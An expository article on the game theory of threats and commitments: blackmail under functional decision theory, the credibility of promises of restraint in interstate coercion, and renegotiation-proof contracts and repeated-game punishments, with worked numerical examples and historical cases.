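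The blackmailer has good reason to predict carefully, because she would gain only $1,000 if the victim paid and would lose $1,000,000 if the victim refused. She should start the program only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the victim will pay. The demander who loses only 10 by inflicting the harm can be careless, since it needs only a 20 per cent chance that the target will yield. A reputation for refusing therefore protects a target best against demanders who would lose a lot by carrying out their threats.

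A policy of refusing to pay gives no protection against a demander who has not tried to predict the target's answer. If the blackmailer starts the program for everyone, the victim's policy does not affect whether he gets a letter, and he should pay even under functional decision theory. The victim therefore has to know what kind of blackmailer he faces, and a mistake could cost him $1,000,000. A demander may also commit early so that the target's disposition cannot influence it, and the outcome then depends on who commits first.

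The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2018 that the victim has already received the letter. He can no longer avoid being blackmailed, so it is irrelevant that people who refuse to pay are rarely blackmailed. In "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory" (2019), William MacAskill gave a more extreme example. You must take one of two boxes. The left one contains a visible bomb that will certainly burn you to death if you take that box. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb in the left box because she expected you to take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because people who would take it even after seeing a bomb almost never find one there, and they save $100. MacAskill thinks it cannot be rational to burn to death to save $100 when you can see the bomb.

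Defenders reply that one should judge a way of deciding by how well it does across all the situations it might lead to, including those in which the prediction prevents the bomb or the letter. The critics accept that it may be best to *be* the kind of person who refuses, but deny that this settles what to do once the letter has come. Gauthier and Lewis have the same disagreement about the demander rather than the target. On either view, an agent that can choose its disposition before anyone predicts its behavior has reason to become a refuser, if refusing would prevent enough threats.

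### Whether the other side can see the disposition

Being disposed to carry out threats benefits a demander, and being disposed to refuse demands benefits a target, only if the other side can detect the disposition. Otherwise it has no effect until the time comes to act on it, and then it does harm. Gauthier assumes that people are poor deceivers and good judges of one another's sincerity. Parfit accepts this assumption only for the sake of argument, and points out that it would be best to appear to have such a disposition while remaining prudent.

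Real people's intentions are harder to detect than the billionaire in the toxin puzzle supposes. *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle* (Wapner, 2024) replaces him with an imperfect lie detector. Wapner treats current estimates with caution, but they suggest that lie detector tests correctly identify 70 to 80 per cent of true statements and a similar share of lies.

Suppose that the target in the worked example has a test of sincerity that is right 75 per cent of the time, and yields whenever the test indicates that the demander is sincere. A demander who really intends to inflict the harm gets the asset three times in four and otherwise loses 10 by inflicting it, for an average gain of 27.5. A bluffer gets the asset one time in four and otherwise backs down, for an average gain of 10, so the demander does better with the real intention. But if the demander would lose 200 by inflicting the harm,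 the real intention brings an average loss of 20, while bluffing still brings an average gain of 10. Such a demander would do better to bluff unless the test was right more than about 86 per cent of the time. If the target realised that most demanders of this kind were bluffing, it would stop relying on the test.

The target's prior opinion of the demander's sincerity also matters. With a test that is right 75 per cent of the time, a target that initially put the chance of sincerity below 18 per cent would refuse whatever the result, and one that put it above 67 per cent would always yield. A sincere demander whom nobody expects to be sincere therefore needs either a much better test or some outward sign of its sincerity. People usually provide such a sign through a stake, a delegate or a record of past behaviour, and a computer program could show the other side its code.

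## The promise to hold back

A target that fully believes a threat may still refuse if it doubts that yielding will spare it. In the worked example, even if harm is certain after a refusal, the target gains nothing by yielding once *r*, the probability of harm after compliance, reaches 0.6. This limit rises with the severity of the harm. If the harm meant a loss of 1,000, the target would yield as long as *r* was below 0.96, so someone facing ruin may yield even when the promise to hold back is very doubtful.

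Expecting new demands has much the same effect as expecting harm. Suppose the demander never harms a target that complies, but after each success returns with probability *s* to demand something else worth 40. A target that always yields loses 40/(1 − *s*) on average. If *s* is above 0.6, this is more than the 100 it would lose from the harm, so it does better to refuse the first demand, provided the demander can inflict the harm only once.

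An ordinary demander seems to have no reason to harm a target that has complied, since it would lose 10 and gain nothing. Pauly (2025) notes in *The Art of Coercion*, a study of threats between states, that many theorists have therefore taken the promise of restraint for granted. Schelling, however, thought the promise was especially hard to make in compellence. A side that tells its enemy to move back a mile must also convince the enemy that it won't then demand a second mile, and Schelling could think of little that would do this except a long record of keeping such promises.

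### Why a demander might not hold back

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, but both know he will have no reason to keep that promise once he is free. The kidnapper may therefore kill someone he would rather release. Because the prisoner's promise can't be trusted, the kidnapper's own promise of release can't be either, and a family that understands this has less reason to pay a ransom.

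A blackmailer has a simpler motive for breaking his word, since he can then make another demand. In 2005 Slantchev applied this to North Korea, whose nuclear programme had already won it concessions from the United States. He asked why it would give up something so profitable, and why the Americans should make more concessions in return for a promise to do so. This problem also hurts the blackmailer, because a target that expects the demands to continue forever may refuse the first one.

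Some demanders mean to hold back but cannot control what happens. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of Pauly's book, describes a German commander outside Rotterdam in 1940 who threatened to bomb the city and had a raid prepared to make the threat more believable. The city surrendered, but his order to stop the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers dropped sixty tons of explosives. Allies can cause the same problem, since a target that satisfies one of them may still have to fear the others.

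The same chapter discusses WannaCry, a 2017 attack that encrypted the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. Because the files were already encrypted, the attackers could offer only a promise to restore them. They did little to show that they would keep this promise, and in most cases they made little effort to restore the files of people who paid. After a week about 300 victims had paid, for a total of $95,000. Distrust was not the only reason so few paid, because some victims presumably had copies of their files or nothing on the computer worth $300.

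### Why strength makes restraint harder to believe

Myerson argues that weak states have more trouble proving their resolve and powerful ones more trouble proving their restraint. A demander's threat to fight and its promise to hold back are both credible only if keeping its word is worth more to it than what it would lose by fighting and more than what it would gain by making another demand. Suppose a reputation for keeping its word is worth 50 to a demander. A weak demander that would lose 100 by fighting, and could gain only 5 by making another demand, will keep its promise but not carry out its threat. A strong demander that would lose 2 by fighting, and could gain 80 by making another demand, will carry out its threat but not keep its promise.

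Politicians often say that appeasement only encourages further demands. Myerson points out that a state making threats is asking to be appeased, so it should not want its adversaries to believe that appeasing it will lead to more demands. He adds that a promise of restraint can sometimes work without a threat. If an adversary plans to retaliate for an attack only because it thinks it must do so to deter another, a believable promise not to attack again removes its motive.

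The steps a demander takes to make its threat more credible tend to make its promise to hold back less credible. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma and uses it to explain why powerful states are so bad at coercion. Different studies put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 per cent, and that of stronger states' attempts at compellence at 36 per cent.

The political scientist Todd Sechser offers two other explanations for these failures. *Goliath's Curse* (2010) argues that a weak state may resist a demand it could otherwise accept because yielding would invite more demands. A challenger that understood this could ask for less or offer something in return, but a militarily strong challenger is more likely to misjudge how much the target cares about its reputation. His later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, attributes the failures to the size of the demand. Powerful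 states ask for more because they have less to fear from a refusal.

A variation on the worked example illustrates this second explanation. The demander now chooses how much to ask for, and a refusal always leads to harm. Seven targets in ten would give up anything worth less than 100 to avoid the harm, but the other three only things worth less than 60.

- If it asks for just under 60, every target yields and the demander gains about 60.
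- If it asks for just under 100, three targets in ten refuse. A demander that loses 10 by inflicting the harm gains about 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67 on average, so it takes the risk.
- A demander that loses 50 by inflicting the harm would average only 55 by asking for the larger amount, so it asks for 60 and never fails.

The stronger demander therefore fails more often, even though nobody doubts that it would carry out its threat if refused and hold back if the target complied. The example also illustrates Sechser's less obvious conclusion, that threats succeed more often against targets the demander believes to be resolute. If half the targets would give up only 60, even the stronger demander would average 45 by asking for 100. It would therefore ask for the smaller amount, and every target would yield.

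Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939 fits any of these explanations, so it cannot be used to choose between them. Stalin wanted territory and bases to protect Leningrad, and his army was far stronger than Finland's. The Finns refused, fought for over three months, and lost more land than he had first demanded, while perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. The Finns may have expected further demands, or hoped to discourage them, or simply thought Stalin was asking too much.

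Strength may also help a threat succeed. Post and Sechser note in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining* that some theorists think mobilising forces gives a state leverage by shifting the balance of power in its favour, while others think it works by tying the state's hands, making it harder to back down.

### Testing whether the promise matters

In a survey experiment reported in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro varied strength and past restraint separately. In March 2018, they asked 1,028 Americans to act as advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatens to pressure American forces in the East China Sea if the United States refuses. Some respondents read that China had military superiority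 in the region, and others that the United States did. They also read either that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam to divide some other islands, or that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

The table gives the average change that each piece of information produced:

| | China is stronger | China kept its earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No clear effect |
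| Belief in the promise of restraint (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

China's strength made its promise to hold back less believable, as Myerson and Pauly would expect. But it increased belief in the threat by about twice as much, so overall respondents were more willing to give in to a stronger China. Cebul and colleagues think strength might make people less willing to give in if they already took the threat seriously. The typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for strength to make the threat more believable. A record of restraint made respondents more willing to give in without weakening the threat, so a state making a demand can at least partly escape the assurance dilemma.

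The published averages also show that respondents thought the American answer made little difference. If both scales run from 0 to 4, those who read that China was stronger rated the likelihood of Chinese pressure at about 2.2 whether the United States refused or gave in. The two questions differed slightly, since the one about giving in asked about pressure "at a later date", which allows more time for something to go wrong. Even so, these respondents saw the threat as almost unconditional. The effects in the table are modest, and they come from citizens imagining a crisis. Cebul and colleagues expect officials to react in the same direction, but they did not survey any.

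In *Goliath's Curse*, a target resists to discourage later demands. The experiment supports a different explanation, in which, Cebul and colleagues argue, a target may resist because it expects later demands whatever it does and would rather keep what it has for now. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that states yielded more readily when the challenger was in a poor position to make further challenges. Both explanations predict this, because both attribute resistance to the prospect of further demands.

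Pauly studied four attempts to stop nuclear weapons programmes, using the targets' own records where he could. South African leaders in the 1970s and 1980s saw little point in giving way because they expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. In Iraq in the 1990s, Saddam Hussein was recorded telling his advisers that the country could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he stopped making concessions. The recording is valuable evidence because a leader who has refused a demand has an obvious motive to claim in public that he would have been punished anyway, but less reason to pretend so to his own advisers.

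The two successful bargains came after the states making the demands had worked to make their promises believable. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Qaddafi, feared that the Americans and British would disarm him and then attack. The two governments excluded people who might wreck a deal and showed Libya how much they already knew about its programme, so that a confession would not give them new reasons to punish it. Libya agreed to disarm in 2003. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, after the United States had separated the nuclear sanctions from those over Iran's missiles and foreign policy.

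Iran's concession in 2003 fits Pauly's theory less well. After the American invasion of Iraq, Iran cut back its weapons work although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly answers that the concession was only partial and that a severe threat needs less assurance to succeed, which agrees with the worked example. This answer also makes his theory hard to refute, because one can attribute any concession made without assurance to an unusually severe threat. Counting partial and temporary concessions, he finds that threats succeeded in 15 of 21 attempts to stop nuclear programmes, about twice the usual rate for coercion. He does not offer this figure as evidence for his theory.

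Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, give assurances a smaller role than Pauly does. In their model, threats are useful in most disputes because there is usually a range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat can win a better one. Assurances are necessary only when there would otherwise be war, either because the sides place too little value on a compromise or because power is shifting. Pauly says that some assurance is always necessary. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an assurance. Pauly includes the promise implied by any threat, while Kydd and McManus model assurances that leaders give openly and are punished at home for breaking. A demander need not promise restraint openly if everyone can see that it has no reason to make another demand.

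### When one side will soon be stronger

A promise of restraint can fail even when both sides know everything about each other. The political scientist James Fearon explained how in 1995, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. A state that is growing stronger may sincerely want a moderate settlement today, but it cannot commit itself not to demand more once it is stronger. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

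Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute a province that yields income of 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, the declining state wins with probability 0.7, the winner keeps the income for both years, and each side loses 10. War is then worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to the declining state and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to the rising one. Both would prefer to split the income 70 to 30 each year, which would give them 140 and 60.

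By the second year, however, the rising state will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. Fighting for that year's income will be worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to it, so it will no longer settle for 30, and the declining state will get at most 20. Even if the rising state gives up all of the first year's income, the declining state gets no more than 120 in total. It fights now because that gets it 130. If the rising state's chance of winning were to stay below 80 per cent, a large enough concession in the first year would keep the peace.

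Learning more about the rising state's character doesn't help here, because the declining state already knows exactly what the rising state will want. Cebul and colleagues argue that a reputation for restraint can reassure a target that is unsure of the demander's aims, but it solves the commitment problem only if the demander would lose enough by damaging that reputation. In the example, the rising state would have to lose more than 50 by breaking the agreement, because it would gain 50 by demanding 80 instead of the 30 it had promised to accept.

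Sometimes a concession shifts the balance of power, because what the demander asks for is also what would have protected the target from the next demand. When Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications. Hitler had said he wanted no more territory in Europe, but less than six months later he occupied Prague. Hawaii's case was slower and involved no army. After a trade agreement in 1876, its sugar industry came to depend on American buyers, and when the agreement came up for renewal, the United States demanded exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor.

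### Making restraint believable

One way to make a promise believable is to give the other side a hostage, something valuable that one will lose by breaking one's word. Schelling's prisoner can confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that he too has something to fear from the police. The kidnapper can then believe his promise to stay silent. But the kidnapper can also blackmail him, and the prisoner's only protection is that he can still identify the kidnapper.

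A demander can leave a deposit with a third party and agree to lose it if, after the target complies, the demander harms the target or makes a new demand. If a second demand would bring the demander 40, the deposit has to be more than 40. The deposit must be at risk only after compliance, because a demander that would also lose it for punishing a refusal would have less reason to carry out the threat.

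The weak point of leaving a deposit with a third party is that a powerful demander can often put pressure on whoever holds it. In 2023 the United States agreed to let Iran use $6 billion of its frozen oil revenue in return for the release of five American detainees. The money went to Qatar, which was to oversee its use, and Iran freed the detainees in September. After Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel in October, the United States persuaded Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had received any of it.

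An immediate payment needs no third party. The side payments Sechser suggests do not remove the target's suspicions, as Pauly objects, but they can compensate for them. If *p* is 1 and *r* is 0.7, the target in the worked example loses 110 on average by yielding and 100 by refusing, so a payment of more than 10 in advance would make it yield. The rising state could likewise keep the peace by paying the declining one 15 on top of the first year's income. That would leave the declining state with 135 and the rising state with 65, both more than they would have if they fought. But a rising state that is still poor may not have the money, and a promise to pay later has the original problem that it may not be believed.

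The two sides can also proceed by small steps. Myerson suggests that a series of small rewards, each in answer to a small concession, can build confidence in larger ones. Suppose that the target hands over its asset in ten slices worth 4 each, and that the demander could gain 10 at any point by breaking its word. The demander will keep its word after the first slice, when 36 is still to come, but not after the ninth, when only 4 is left. A target that foresees this will withhold the last slices, which gives the demander a reason to cheat earlier, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier slice, back to the first, as it did for the chain store. Small steps therefore work best when the relationship has no fixed end or when the target thinks the demander may be honest by nature. They don't work for something that cannot be divided, and they are dangerous if each slice leaves the target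 less able to resist.

Outside judges can give a state more to lose by breaking a promise. Myerson observes that neither a state's adversaries nor its own officials can be trusted to say honestly whether it has kept its word. The most useful judges are observers whom the state doesn't control and who are not hostile to it. A powerful state therefore gains from a reputation for obeying international law, because others can then see when it has broken its own rules. An adversary may also find a small country's promise easier to believe if it expects the country's powerful protector to condemn any breach.

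These judges can criticise a state but usually cannot stop it. In the example of the rising state, their disapproval would have to leave it worse off by more than 50. Their verdict must also match what the adversary believes, or it will not be reassuring. Writing down exact conditions for the judges to apply does not solve the problem. Myerson warns that the other side may find a way to meet the conditions that is just as harmful as the behaviour they were meant to prevent. He prefers general principles and a sympathetic judge, which leaves more room for argument about whether anyone has broken a promise.

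The surest way to promise not to use a weapon is to get rid of it, but a demander that does this before the target has complied no longer has a threat. Ideally, the target's compliance should itself remove the demander's power to do harm. Pauly's concluding chapter gives the example of Turkey, which threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped to pay for them. The aid Turkey received in 2016 went towards housing and feeding refugees on Turkish soil, which made Turkey less likely to put them on buses to Greece. Sanctions can have an expiry date, so that they end unless the government acts to renew them. This is a weaker commitment than giving up the power to impose sanctions, because a legislature can pass the same law again.

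Few threats disappear so easily. An army that withdraws from a border can come back, and engineers who have dismantled a weapon still know how to build one. A blackmailer with a photograph could once hand over the negative, though the victim had to trust that there were no other prints. Handing over a digital file proves nothing, since the blackmailer can keep a perfect copy.

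## When a commitment is renegotiated

Schelling's house buyer needed a third party who would refuse to release him from his bet. Such a person may be hard to find. Once a threat has failed, carrying it out may hurt everyone the commitment binds, and they can all gain by agreeing to cancel it, which economists call renegotiation. A target that foresees this has no more reason to yield than if the commitment had never existed. Renegotiation can undo both contracts with third parties and the punishments that sustain a lasting relationship.

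### Buying back a contract

In the worked example, suppose that the demander signs a contract to pay a third party 30 if it backs down after a refusal. The target refuses anyway. The possible results are now:

| After the refusal | Demander | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Demander inflicts the harm | −10 | 0 |
| Demander backs down and pays the penalty | −30 | 30 |
| Demander buys its release for 5 and backs down | −5 | 5 |

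Suppose a demander signs a contract to pay a third party 30 if the target refuses and the demander doesn't inflict the threatened harm. Inflicting the harm would lose the demander only 10, so the threat would be credible if the contract couldn't be renegotiated. But the third party gets nothing if the demander inflicts the harm, so both would be better off tearing up the contract for any payment between 0 and 10, such as 5. Raising the penalty to 3,000 would make no difference, since the third party would never collect that either. The target can work this out in advance, so it refuses. The demander then loses 5, when it would have lost nothing without the contract.

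*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* points out that a firm can quickly undo a contract whenever that suits everyone who signed it. A large factory built to scare off competitors is a firmer commitment, because the firm cannot escape it by signing a piece of paper. Economists had argued in the 1980s that a firm's debts, or the way it paid its managers, could commit it to compete aggressively, but most of them had ignored renegotiation.

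*Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) explains that a contract with a third party changes the outcome of a game only by making a player do something, at some point, that the player would not otherwise want to do. If the contract works, play never reaches that point, but if it did, the player and the third party could both gain by changing the contract. If they can do so freely, the only possible outcomes are those that would have occurred without a contract.

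Promises of restraint have the same weakness. Suppose a demander has left a deposit of 50 with a third party and will lose it by making a new demand. If the new demand would bring in 40, the demander and the third party can agree to reduce the forfeit to 20 and share the proceeds. The target can block this change, which would hurt it, if the contract also requires its consent. Requiring the target's consent cannot protect a threat, because the target would gladly agree to cancel it.

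### Contracts that survive

Renegotiation can fail when one side knows something the other does not. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considered a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the competitor enters, the contract commits the firm to producing more than would then be sensible. If the firm and its workers have the same information, they will rewrite the contract after entry, so it does not deter the competitor. But if one of them has private information, they may be unable to agree on a cut in production, which gives the competitor reason to stay out.

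The worked example shows how this can happen if only the demander knows what it would lose by inflicting the harm. The loss is equally likely to be 2 or 18, so the average is still 10. After a refusal, the third party makes one final offer to release the demander from the penalty of 30. If it asks for 2, the demander always accepts. If it asks for just under 18, the demander accepts half the time, which brings in almost 9 on average. The third party therefore asks for the higher price, and a demander that would lose only 2 inflicts the harm instead of paying. The probability of harm after a refusal is one half. The target yields if that probability is at least 0.4, so the threat works.

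Dewatripont observes that private information usually hurts people who want to share risks, but can help those who want to commit themselves against an outsider. This advantage may not last if there is time for more offers. A third party that had asked for 18 and been turned down would conclude that the demander stood to lose only 2, and would lower its price. A demander that stood to lose 18 might wait for the lower price.

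Gerratana and Kockesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, studied such contracts in a wider range of games. They found that if outsiders can see the contract, the player who moves second (the demander, in a standoff) gets the best result available from any plan that would survive renegotiation.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, found that a contract with an agent cannot commit the person who hires him if the target cannot see the contract and everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems between the two, such as getting the agent to work hard. The game then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with an agent as without one.

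Even with this result, a hidden contract can still help the demander. The worked example has a Nash equilibrium in which the target yields to an empty threat, and a hidden contract can back that threat. If the target expects the demander to have signed a binding contract, it yields. The demander then never has to carry out the threat, and so has no reason not to sign. But if the target expects no contract, it refuses, and the demander gains nothing by signing one that the target will never see. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite earlier work by Koçkesen and Efe Ok showing that hidden contracts that can't be renegotiated can support any Nash equilibrium outcome, including those that backward induction rules out.

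Katz thought his conditions would typically fail in practice. An employer may adopt some terms only to motivate an agent or share risks with him, and these terms can also commit the agent in his dealings with others. Outsiders who never see the contract can still guess that it contains such terms, because the employer would want them anyway.

#### A third party that cannot see what happened

Gerratana and Koçkesen found another obstacle to renegotiation. The third party may be able to see what the demander does but not what the target did first. In a version of the worked example that follows their reasoning, inflicting the harm costs the demander 10 after a refusal but 30 after compliance, perhaps because it would also lose its reputation for keeping its word. The demander signs a contract to pay the third party 20 whenever it holds back. Since the third party expects to collect this, it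 can pay the demander a similar sum for the contract at the start. Leaving that sum aside, the demander's payoffs are:

| | Inflicts the harm | Holds back and pays 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Target has refused | −10 | −20 |
| Target has yielded | 10 | 20 |

The demander inflicts the harm after a refusal and holds back after compliance, as it threatened and promised. If the target refused, the demander would like to pay the third party 5 to release it from the contract. But it would make the same offer if the target had yielded, to save 15 of the 20 it would owe, so the third party cannot tell the two cases apart. The third party expects the target to yield and the full 20 to be paid, so it turns the offer down. The target knows that the demander could not get out of the contract, so it yields.

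The scheme fails with the original payoffs because inflicting the harm lowers the demander's payoff by 10 whatever the target does. Any payment large enough to make the demander punish a refusal would also make it harm a target that had yielded, so the threat would no longer be conditional. In a public standoff, it is also hard to keep the third party from learning of a refusal, which is usually widely reported. Such ignorance is easier to imagine in business, where a bank may see how much its client has invested but not what the client's competitors did beforehand.

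#### Other obstacles to a release

Releasing a player from a commitment also requires some way of sharing the gain. Gerratana and Koçkesen cite a model by Bensaid and Gary-Bobo in which a contract can still commit a player because the two parties cannot compensate each other freely. Voters who punish a leader's empty threats are also a kind of third party, but he may not need to compensate them. If they dislike the war more than his breaking his word, they can let him off. Polls on Syria in 2013 suggest that many Americans were ready to do so.

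The demander can make a release harder to obtain by dividing the penalty among many people. Suppose that it owes ten people 3 each if it backs down, and offers each of them 0.5 to waive the debt. If nine agree and the tenth insists on the full 3, the demander will still back down, because that costs it 7.5 and inflicting the harm costs 10. Each person would therefore like to be the only one who holds out, but if three hold out, backing down costs 12.5 and the demander inflicts the harm.

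A third party whose business is holding stakes may also refuse to release any client. If releasing one would cost it more than 10 in fees from later clients, the two sides can't agree on a price. The demander is then relying on the third party's reputation instead of its own.

### Punishments that both sides would rather skip

Two parties who deal with each other repeatedly may need no contract, because each can punish the other's misconduct later. Myerson's two-round example, in which betrayal leads to a worse second round, works in this way. The players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to be friendly or aggressive:

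| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Both friendly | 30 each | 50 each |
| Both aggressive | 20 each | 20 each |
| One friendly, one aggressive | 0 and 50 | 0 and 40 |

The first round is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both do better if both are friendly than if both are aggressive. The second round has a good equilibrium, (50, 50), and a bad one, (20, 20). The players reach the bad one only if either was aggressive in the first round. Losing 30 later outweighs gaining 20 now if the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round, is above two thirds.

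Subgame perfection requires only that neither player, acting alone, would want to depart from the punishment. Neither would, because a player who is friendly to an aggressive opponent gets 0 instead of 20. But before the second round the betrayer can suggest that they both forget what happened, and the victim would gain 30 by agreeing. If both expect this, betrayal will go unpunished, so both are aggressive in the first round. Without discounting, each ends up with 20 + 50 = 70 instead of the 80 they could have had.

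Ray's lecture notes, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006), describe the same paradox in a similar game. Theorists often assume that players will settle on a good equilibrium because they can talk before the game begins. It would be odd for those players to then stop talking and carry out a punishment that neither wants.

When a relationship has a known end, we can test whether a plan would survive renegotiation by starting with the last round. We keep only the equilibria that no other equilibrium beats for both players, then ask what earlier behaviour they can support. In Myerson's example, this leaves only (50, 50) in the second round, so the players have no way to punish an earlier betrayal.

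Some punishments pass the test because they leave the punisher no worse off. In an example of Ray's, a lender can make a borrower use a loan for a good project or a bad one. Suppose that interest is 10 per cent and the penalty for default is 110, so that a borrower with nothing else to lose will repay a loan of at most 100. If defaulting also means having to use the next loan for the bad project, which would bring the borrower 22 less, he will repay up to 132, and the lender can safely lend 120. The lender earns the same interest on both projects, so it has no reason to relent after a default.

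The arrangement can still break down from time to time. Suppose the bad project can use at most 110. When the next loan will be 120, switching to the bad project would cost the lender interest as well, so the lender and borrower would agree not to switch. The borrower can then default on the present loan without fearing the switch, so the lender will lend only 100. Over a long relationship with a fixed end, the loans alternate between 120 and 100, even though nobody has defaulted and the projects have not changed.

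### What counts as renegotiation-proof

When a relationship has no fixed end, the analysis cannot work backward from a last round. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) proposes a test for this case. An equilibrium prescribes what the players will do after every possible history, including histories in which someone has cheated, and the test compares these prescriptions with one another. The equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it is subgame perfect and none of its prescriptions is better for both players than another. If one were, players facing the worse prescription would agree to behave as though the other history had occurred.

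Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma fails this weak test, because both players get 20 a round after a betrayal, while the same equilibrium gives them 30 a round if nobody betrays. An equilibrium in which both players are always aggressive passes, because it prescribes the same thing after every history. The test rules out only inconsistency, so it allows a relationship that is consistently bad.

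Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same condition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* and called it internal consistency. They differ from Farrell and Maskin over how to compare equilibria. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and, after any history, no other equilibrium that passes it is better for both players. This rules out permanent aggression when a good alternative exists. But some games have no equilibrium that passes the strong test, and Farrell and Maskin admit that it may be too strict, because it lets a player reject an equilibrium by pointing to another that is not believable either.

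Bernheim and Ray's solution always exists. They consider sets of outcomes that pass the weak test. One set directly dominates another if something in the first is better for both players than something in the second, and indirectly dominates it if a chain of such steps connects them. A set is consistent if it dominates every set that dominates it. Players who are tempted to switch to a better arrangement might then hold back, reasoning that the same sort of temptation would undermine the new arrangement too. Farrell and Maskin object that the players may switch anyway, especially if the new arrangement is also consistent.

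### A punishment that the victim wants to carry out

Farrell conjectured in 1983 that the possibility of renegotiation would destroy all cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986, published 1989). He showed that if the players are patient enough, punishments that benefit the punisher can sustain any outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone.

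Suppose that the players repeat Myerson's first-round game indefinitely. They are friendly until one betrays the other. In the next round the betrayer must be friendly while the victim is aggressive, so the betrayer gets 0 and the victim gets 50. Then both are friendly again. If the betrayer will not take his punishment, it starts again in the following round. Nobody gains by departing from this scheme if the discount factor is at least two thirds:

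- A player who betrays a friendly partner gets 50 instead of 30, and then 0 instead of 30 in the next round. He gains 20 now and loses 30 later.
- A betrayer who refuses his punishment gets 20 instead of 0, and then 0 instead of 30 because the punishment starts again. He too gains 20 now and loses 30 later.
- A victim who carries out the punishment gets 50, and would get only 30 by forgiving.

The betrayer would want to renegotiate, but the victim would lose 20 by agreeing. No other way of continuing the game would be better for both, so the scheme passes the strong test as well as the weak one.

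Permanent retaliation requires the same patience. It lowers the betrayer's payoff by 10 in every later round. If *d* is the discount factor, that loss is worth 10*d*/(1 − *d*) today, which reaches 20 when *d* is two thirds. At that value, getting 0 once and 30 in every round after is worth the same as getting 20 forever, so the single round of punishment is just as severe for the betrayer and far better for the victim.

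In Schelling's terms, van Damme replaced a threat with a warning, because the victim of a betrayal now announces a punishment he would be willing to carry out. But the scheme depends on the betrayer accepting the punishment, which he does only because he wants the friendly relationship back. This may be true of trading partners, but a blackmailer's victim only wants the blackmailer to leave him alone. The demander in the worked example also has no way to profit from a refusal.

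Many other relationships fall between these extremes. Farrell and Maskin show that, in general, a punishment must hold the cheat below his usual payoff while giving the punisher at least as much as usual. This is difficult if the cheat usually gets very little. Suppose two patient firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and agree to share the largest profit they can make together. The agreement passes the weak test only if each firm gets more than a ninth of that profit. If they compete by setting prices, each needs almost a third, because a firm being punished can slightly undercut its punisher. No agreement passes the strong test in the price-setting case. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) corrects a mistake in the proof of the general condition by making the condition slightly stricter.

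### When forgiveness is costly, slow or distrusted

All of these tests assume that people can renegotiate easily and that the old agreement loses its force once they have. Neither assumption is reliable. Two computer programs might strike a new bargain before a conflict begins, but two governments may need weeks, and the punishment may be over by then. People who have just been betrayed also have reason to doubt the betrayer's promise to behave better.

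Even the betrayer may have reason to distrust forgiveness. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Geir Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to the original rules. Suppose the rules call for a punishment that hurts both players, and the players agree to skip it. The victim can pretend to go along, take advantage of the betrayer's friendliness, and then invoke the rules again. Since neither player was following the rules, both count as offenders and neither is punished. A betrayer who expects this may prefer the original punishment. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats a proposal to renegotiate as a move in the game, and the players' plans can include a response to it.

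Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, tested the theory with an experiment much like Myerson's example. Two sellers chose a low, medium or high price in each of two rounds. If both chose the high price in the first round, each earned 60, but a seller who undercut the other with the medium price earned 114. The second round had three equilibria, worth 30, 90 and 120 to each seller. Falling from 120 to 90 would cost a cheat only 30, less than the 54 gained by undercutting, so only the threat of falling to 30 could deter cheating. Carrying out that threat would cost the victim 90 too. The theory therefore predicted that sellers who could talk between the rounds would agree on 120 whatever had happened, and that nobody would keep to the high price in the first round.

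The opposite happened. When the sellers could not communicate, high prices in the first round soon collapsed. When they could chat freely before the game, cooperation began well, declined and then recovered. When they could also chat between rounds, cooperation was even more common and never declined.

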